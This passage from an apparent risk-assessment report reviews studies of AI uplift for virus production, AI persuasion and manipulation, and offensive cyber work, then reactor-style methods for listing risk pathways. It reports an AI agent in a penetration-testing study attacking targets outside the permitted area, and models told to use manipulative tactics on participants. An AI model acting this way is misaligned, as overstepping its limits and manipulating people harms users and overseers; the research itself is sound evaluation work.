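The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to a chatbot group. The internet group could use search engines, watch YouTube and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone, and firewalls blocked chatbots. The chatbot group had the same internet access plus the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before being assigned, so that both groups would start with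 the same training. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so the scientists assessing them did not know whose they were.

Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the trial began. It was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Active Site gives the rates for single tasks in its own summary of the trial:

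| Task | Chatbot group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people in the chatbot group and five in the internet group. The P value was as high as 0.759 because the chatbot group did slightly worse and Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the chatbot group as the one observed.

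Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference in the table narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of those with a chatbot succeeded, against 63 per cent of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The chatbot group as a whole also succeeded about six days earlier. These results are less firm than they look, because leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will come out significant by luck. People traditionally learn to work cleanly and judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor, yet more than half of those with neither a chatbot nor a mentor succeeded, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected.

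The researchers also measured how far people got by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. For each task, the researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that chatbot users tended to reach a later step, and the results ranged from 81 to 96 per cent. These are probabilities that chatbots helped at all, and a very small benefit could produce them. The count of 21 out of 22 also overstates the evidence, because the steps are not independent. People have to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for many steps.

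### Nine completions

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent in the internet group and 40.4 per cent in the chatbot group. With so few completions, the trial had much less power than they intended. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds from a base of 6.6 per cent gives a completion rate of about 12 per cent. So if chatbots had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

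The chatbot group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting completion to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more completions in the chatbot group would have put it ahead, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

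Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one model to get a steadier estimate. They estimate that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, because so few people had finished. It also assumes that results on the easier tasks are informative about the harder ones. If so, these models probably gave these participants a modest benefit on average, and are unlikely to have given them a large one.

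Most forecasters had expected more participants to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, although Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were too small for firm comparisons. If that pattern is real, the virologists, who knew the work best, underestimated its difficulty for beginners the most.

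The surprise had less effect on respondents' view of the danger. They had also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimate. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded against 5 per cent of the internet group, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only about doubled their original estimate. That is reasonable if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are not novices.

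### Bad advice or unskilled hands

This result could reflect either bad advice or participants' lack of manual skill. The DNA-joining task helps to separate these explanations because it started at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a method of joining them before doing anything by hand.

Of the 77 people in the chatbot group, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded. The other 44 appeared to have started with a workable plan and failed in the lab, which would make practical skill the main obstacle.

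Rodriguez and colleagues checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21 per cent of all 56 participants but 41 per cent of those 29.

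The recount greatly changes a rough estimate of the benefit of better advice. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, a success rate of 12 in 56 implies that about 13 would have succeeded. That is only one more than actually did, so better advice would have made almost no difference on this task. At a rate of 12 in 29, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly double the actual number.

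The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because people who chose well may also have done the lab work more carefully. The recount also doesn't show that chatbots made anyone worse off. The internet group had to make the same choices, and Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although the recount suggests that requests are a poor guide to what people used.

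Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice with that of 2026 models. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could matter a good deal for beginners, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial with more advanced models could show greater uplift.

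Models have not mastered this kind of work, however. *BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers the design and planning of DNA assembly. The strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall. It failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol-development tasks even with ten attempts at each. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. Its failed plans tended to be nearly right, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check but a novice is unlikely to notice. Both findings can be right, since Hong and colleagues had simplified their version of the task, and a model may now get the simple version right but still fail on realistic ones.

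How long an assessor can rely on the 2025 result depends on whether lack of practical skill or wrong advice was the bigger obstacle. If it was lack of skill, the result should hold for some time, and the assessor can watch for changes in laboratory automation or in how people learn bench skills. If it was wrong advice, the comparison with 2026 models suggests that the result is already going out of date. Readers cannot tell which obstacle mattered more from an assessment that gives only the completion rates and the P value.

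The obstacle may also differ from task to task. Only 18 per cent of the chatbot group produced the virus, so even if everyone had joined the DNA correctly, no more than 18 per cent could have completed all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues' respondents seem to have expected slow progress. Once they knew the 2025 result, their median forecast for the chatbot group was 7 per cent in a repeat with 2026 models and 11 per cent in 2030. They made those forecasts before the recount.

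### Why benchmark scores didn't carry over

By the time of the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But novices with access to o3 and similar models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice at the bench may not know which details are relevant, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong.

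The trial's records of how people used the chatbots fit this explanation. Two in five people in the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could examine pictures of their experiments. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video of a procedure shows things that a written description leaves out. Between weeks two and eight, chatbot users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

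Benchmark questions are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas scientists at the bench deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Many of the questions have also become too easy for models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

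Benchmarks still have some use. A high score may be a better guide to what a model can do for a trained scientist than to what it can do for a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and suggests that its size may depend on what users already know.

### What trials leave out

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published lessons from the Active Site trial by one of the people who ran it. One lesson is that the trial directly tested only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Hong and colleagues add that the trial left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and that participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. The trial also assumed that someone would want to do harm,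 could work in secret and could turn a virus into a weapon. An AI system that helped only with those parts of the pathway would have shown no uplift in the trial.

METR thinks it is still unclear whether such trials underestimate or overestimate the effect of AI in the real world. The results depend on how well participants use a model as well as on what it can do, and many participants may be slow to learn. Other people may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Participants also have a fully equipped laboratory with every material in stock, which few lone attackers would have. This could bias the estimate in either direction, because it removes some obstacles that a chatbot can't help with and others that it might.

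Trials of experts would be harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. It recommends piloting designs for these trials now. Anthropic has run trials with trained biologists, but they covered only written work, not lab work.

Uplift trials are also slow relative to release schedules. Companies often have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures of about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and METR considers finding such people the main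 difficulty.

METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run before each release. Some models would then be in use for months before anyone had tested them in a laboratory. METR considers that tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards. A company cannot do so once it has published a model's weights, because anyone can then download and run the model.

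## Experiments on persuasion and cyber attack

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than biological attacks because they don't need a harmless substitute task. They can have a chatbot argue with volunteers about a real political question and measure whether the volunteers change their minds. They can't easily observe whether people would listen to the chatbot if nobody paid them to, or whether society would be worse off if they did. In cyber security, researchers can safely run a whole attack on a simulated network, but usually nobody is defending that network.

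### How far a conversation moves opinions

In most persuasion experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group skips the conversation or chats about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone's rating moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

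*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

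In these experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, which is at least as large as the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need access to a leading company's best model.

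*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. For the three elections, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted preferences by more than researchers typically find with video adverts. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so a real campaign might have a different effect.

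A misuse assessment also needs a human baseline, because campaigns can already hire people to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary survey workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models beat all of them, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They were still about 4 points behind after eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

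The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead might therefore be smaller in phone calls, or wherever people won't read long messages.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

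Persuasion includes giving someone good reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to separate this from manipulation, which they define as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. They ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or between two health supplements.

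One group read cards with one-sided arguments. A second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and a third talked to a model explicitly told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the model or the cards changed sides. It also shows how many people in each group then donated some of their bonus money to a cause, invested it or paid for a supplement trial with it.

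| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect on opinions was largest in finance and smallest in health, so a test in one domain is a poor guide to another, though part of the difference arose because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The effect on money was smaller than the effect on opinions, and only the finance differences were statistically significant. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

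Telling the model to manipulate made it do so far more often. In the policy studies, 30 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed minds on policy about equally well, so counting manipulative phrases in a model's output does not measure its influence. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though the model may have used them when people resisted.

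The researchers invented all the charities, funds and supplements in these studies because they could not ethically cause real harm. Participants believed they were giving up real money, but nobody lost their savings or took a dangerous supplement.

### From a changed opinion to social harm

A shift on a rating scale is several steps away from harm to society. People have to choose to spend time with the chatbot, stay persuaded long enough to matter, and act differently as a result. This has to happen with enough people that opposing campaigns don't cancel out the effect.

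Studies of paid volunteers provide little evidence about the first step, getting people's attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations engaging. But they had already signed up for a survey. In their work with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute text conversation, the median length in those experiments, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An outside propagandist would have to win the attention that a company running a popular chatbot already has.

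Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. The longest follow-up, in the study with human experts, took place in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. How much this matters depends on the threat model. A campaign in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days, but a campaign to turn people against vaccines needs a much longer effect. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

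The best evidence that AI can change behaviour comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. AI can therefore get people to act, at least when the action takes little effort and a link to it appears straight after the conversation.

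The same experiments cast doubt on using changes in opinion to predict changes in behaviour. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The correlations rest on only 15 and 8 versions of the chatbot, so the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. That suggests a different route to harm, in which AI mobilises people who already agree.

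Donations showed a similar gap between immediate and lasting effects. In the study with human experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected neither effect.

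The effect of rival messages is the least studied step. Each conversation in these experiments presented one side, but voters in an election hear from both. If two campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then shift to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions the models argue for.

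Researchers can accept all these measurements and still disagree about the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that skilled advocacy will no longer be scarce, which could strengthen whoever has the best systems but could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier, who argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, would expect few people to have such conversations. If one voter in fifty (an invented figure) had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be about a quarter of a point. If half of all voters had one, the average shift would be about 6.5 points, twenty-five times as much. By comparison, replacing an elite debater with an AI makes a single conversation only about one and a half times as persuasive. The number of people who have these conversations could therefore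 matter far more than how persuasive each conversation is, which is what these experiments measure.

Even a large and lasting change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Harm is easier to argue for when the new belief is false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. But ordinary political campaigning misleads people too, so an assessor would have to show that people end up with more false beliefs than they would have had without the AI. None of these experiments measures that across a population. They also can't test the worries about the volume of propaganda or the loss of trust in genuine evidence, because both concern public debate rather than one person in one conversation.

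### Attackers with and without AI

Controlled studies of cyber attacks are newer and much smaller. The most relevant is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The trial gave half of its 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, access to leading chatbots from 2025. Participants worked through three "attack chains", each a series of linked questions covering an attack from start to finish.

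The differences in completion were generally not significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains almost everyone failed, with or without AI, so those results can't show whether the AI gave no help or gave a lot of help that still wasn't enough to complete the chain.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If that pattern holds, chatbots of this kind would mainly increase the number of people who seriously attempt an attack, and would do less to improve the attacks themselves. The trial may also understate what the models could do, because half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those people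 had to try at least three more times.

Other evidence suggests that experienced people benefit more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The competition was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also involved agents rather than chatbots. A beginner can ask a chatbot for an explanation, but may not notice when an agent is wasting hours on the wrong approach.

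*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to explore the same simulated network. The people with AI found more genuine weaknesses and got into more of the network, although the highest individual score went to someone without AI. Those with AI also attacked targets outside the permitted area much more often, so having a person in charge did not keep the agent within its limits.

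Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone for the same length of time, and it failed to break into any of the internal machines. Session records show that the attacks tended to take similar paths because everyone had the same model, and that people sometimes got further by redirecting it. In this study, a person working with an agent did better than the agent alone. But it was a single run with one fairly light model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a stronger agent might not need human help.

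### When the agent does the work

Four weeks after the RAND trial appeared, some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person in charge used no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck. Most participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges with eight hours and a chatbot.

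The follow-up used newer models and had them work as agents instead of answering questions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. This hardly matters to an assessor, because the conclusion that AI gives novices little help with cyber attacks, if based on the original trial, would have been out of date almost as soon as the trial was published.

Unlike uplift trials, tests of a model acting alone have no participants or control group, so they measure what the model can do, not how much it adds to what attackers could already do. They are also much faster to repeat. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from an eighteen-month period on two simulated attacks, one of them a 32-step intrusion into a company network. Performance kept rising as the models were allowed more computing power, with no sign of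 levelling off. GPT-5.5 later completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to do so, after Claude Mythos Preview.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend. The RAND trial began in September 2025 and its results came out at the end of May 2026. At the rate AISI estimated, that is long enough for nearly two doublings.

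Agents also undermine the design of uplift trials, which assumes that a person does the work with the AI's help. If the agent can do the whole task, participants' skills matter less, and the result may depend on how willing they are to let it work without interfering. Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 cases of misuse of its models: the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well as attacks become more autonomous.

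A trial also usually counts each participant as one success or failure, while someone with an agent can try again cheaply. If an agent succeeds in two attempts out of ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so a success rate of 20 per cent becomes 89 per cent. That is too pessimistic for a well-defended network, where a failed attempt might alert someone, but it may be about right for a target that nobody is watching.

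Choosing a comparison group also becomes harder. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in various fields. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline keeps rising as everyone gets better tools, so each new model seems to add little even though the total change is large. Another had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, which could change the treatment halfway through a trial.

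Human trials are still useful where people contribute something that the agent lacks, as they did in the study by Yu and colleagues. Trials can also show whether people without technical skills can install and use an agent, though Sperisen and colleagues expect this skill barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

The main gap in these experiments is now the lack of defenders. The challenges in the RAND trial were vulnerable systems with nobody trying to detect the intruder or fight back, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that agents are becoming too capable for such targets to be informative. Testing only attackers also leaves out the help that defenders get from AI. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, although the tests would then be much more expensive to build and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

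## Listing the pathways and allowing for missing ones

Each of these experiments tests a route to harm that someone had already thought of. To estimate the total risk, an assessor also needs to list the other routes and allow for those missing from the list. Reactor analysts draw their lists as diagrams called event trees and fault trees.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward from a first event. The US General Accounting Office (1985), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives a small example that starts with a broken cooling pipe in a reactor. (The office, GAO for short, audits the government for Congress.) The analyst asks in turn whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency pump A supplies coolant, whether pump B does so if A fails, and whether the system that removes leftover heat works. Each answer splits the tree, which ends up with six paths:

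| Shutdown | Pump A | Pump B | Heat removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | Works | No further damage |
| Works | Works | Not needed | Fails | Damage |
| Works | Fails | Works | Works | No further damage |
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Damage |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Irrelevant | Damage |
| Fails | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Damage |

A fault tree, like the earlier one for two pumps, works backward from a failure to its causes. The event tree has a single branch for "Pump A fails", but the pump could fail because it lost power, its motor burnt out, or someone left a valve shut after maintenance. Analysts build a fault tree for each safety system in the event tree and then combine them. If both pumps depend on the same power supply, the combined trees show that the second pump adds less protection than it seems to. GAO reports that one utility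 used this kind of analysis and found that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system.

For AI misuse, an event tree could start with someone deciding to attempt an attack, and a fault tree could start with a successful attack and work back through everything it required. Either diagram contains only what the analyst has thought to include.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

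The first full study of this kind for nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). Its leader, Norman Rasmussen, wanted to estimate the overall risk of an accident by adding up the probabilities of a very large number of failure chains. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer was persuaded by the idea but wondered whether they dared try it before they really knew how.

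The study met fierce criticism, and the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the trees a sound method but found the study's error ranges "greatly understated". They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. Thin data, weak statistics and poor treatment of failures with a shared cause had made the results less certain than they looked. Some of the errors probably made reactors look more dangerous than they were, such as the failure to account for operators improvising during an accident, as staff had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

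Rasmussen's team had also concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. They pointed out that nobody can make a tree complete in the mathematical sense, and proposed the more modest standard of showing with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

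Outside critics had raised some of these problems earlier. An NRC summary of the review says that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent comments, and that the report was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high and the error ranges 13 times too small. The comparison drew on critiques by the electricity industry's own research institute, so it may exaggerate how much WASH-1400 overstated the risk. The two figures are compatible, since analysts can overstate a risk and still be too confident in their estimate.

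The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group that quotes the statement. The list of accident sequences held up better than the total. Rasmussen's team had listed small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding. Six months later, in March 1979, coolant escaped through a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Two official inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. GAO found that specialists in the method thought omissions had little effect on what they learned about a plant, but conceded that a newly discovered type of accident could change the total.

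### What reactor analysts do about omissions

Reactor analysts now have to justify what they leave out. They start by *screening*, or showing that an omitted item can't matter much. Some items can be dropped without calculation, such as avalanches in a desert. For others, Drouin and colleagues give example cut-offs. Analysts may drop any initiating event that they expect less than once in a hundred million years. They may also drop one with a frequency of up to one in a million per reactor-year if it is rare compared with core damage from other causes and two independent safety systems would also have to fail. They must also consider the combined risk of everything they drop, because a hundred events at one in a million per reactor-year add up to one in ten thousand.

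When analysts can't dismiss an item so easily, they may *bound* it by replacing a detailed model with the worst credible case. They could assume that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. For a task that an operator might get wrong, they could set the probability of error to 1. If the risk is still small, they don't need the detailed model.

The same reasoning could apply to a disputed step in a misuse pathway. An assessor could assume, for example, that every attacker succeeds at the laboratory work. If the estimated risk is acceptable even then, the decision doesn't depend on who is right about tacit knowledge. If the estimated risk is unacceptable, the assessor has learned little, because the assumption may be far too pessimistic.

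Engineers rely on *safety margins* to guard against omissions that nobody has noticed. In GAO's example, the designer of a bridge that has to carry ten tons makes it stronger than the calculation requires because concrete varies and workers may misplace the steel. The extra strength also gives some protection against problems nobody foresaw. A margin in the risk estimate can help in a similar way. Drouin and colleagues explain that NRC reviewers ask for the least justification when the estimated risk is at most about a tenth of the acceptance guideline.

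Analysts can also *monitor* a plant after a decision. Drouin and colleagues describe plants that relax special requirements for some equipment, although experts have no agreed model of how this affects reliability. The plant's owner assumes that failures will increase by some factor, shows that the added risk would be small, and then counts failures to check that they stay within the assumed limit. This method doesn't require experts to agree on why the equipment fails, but it does require enough failures to count, so it is better suited to equipment such as valves than to biological attacks.

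### How AI assessments choose scenarios

AI assessors face a very long list of possible scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, narrows the list. For cyber attacks, SaferAI combines a list of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with lists of targets and attack methods, which produces 560 combinations. It favours those that have been common in the past and removes implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems. It also checks that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI might help attackers, which are making them more skilled, letting them do more, and making new attacks possible. SaferAI's companion report on cyber attacks models nine scenarios.

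Nine out of 560 is under 2 per cent, but that percentage is a poor guide to how much of the risk they cover, because a single common type of attack may do more damage than hundreds of rare ones. To judge the coverage, a reader would need to know how much harm the omitted scenarios could add. Murray and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and their instructions for setting a risk threshold include a step for working out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents.

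They also acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios and could miss new ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker or an attack on self-driving cars. They argue that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where past attacks are good evidence of what criminals do. But AI agents acted against real systems in the incidents of July and August 2026, less than a year after the paper came out. Hypothetical scenarios can therefore become real quickly, though these incidents don't show that novel scenarios now account for much of the harm.

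How finely assessors divide a scenario also affects what they miss. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can consider ways in that nobody has written down. If the assessor splits the question into specific methods, the expert can only judge those methods. Murray and colleagues accept this drawback because smaller steps are easier to estimate and to compare with tests of AI models. They stop dividing a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than asking the expert to consider all the routes at once.

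*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) has a much narrower scope. Righetti, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models only attacks in which individuals or groups of up to five people engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He excludes anyone acting under the direction of a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. His own classification of biological threats has five types of attacker, five types of biological agent, four ways of getting the agent and four routes to harm. That makes 400 combinations, though many would make little sense.

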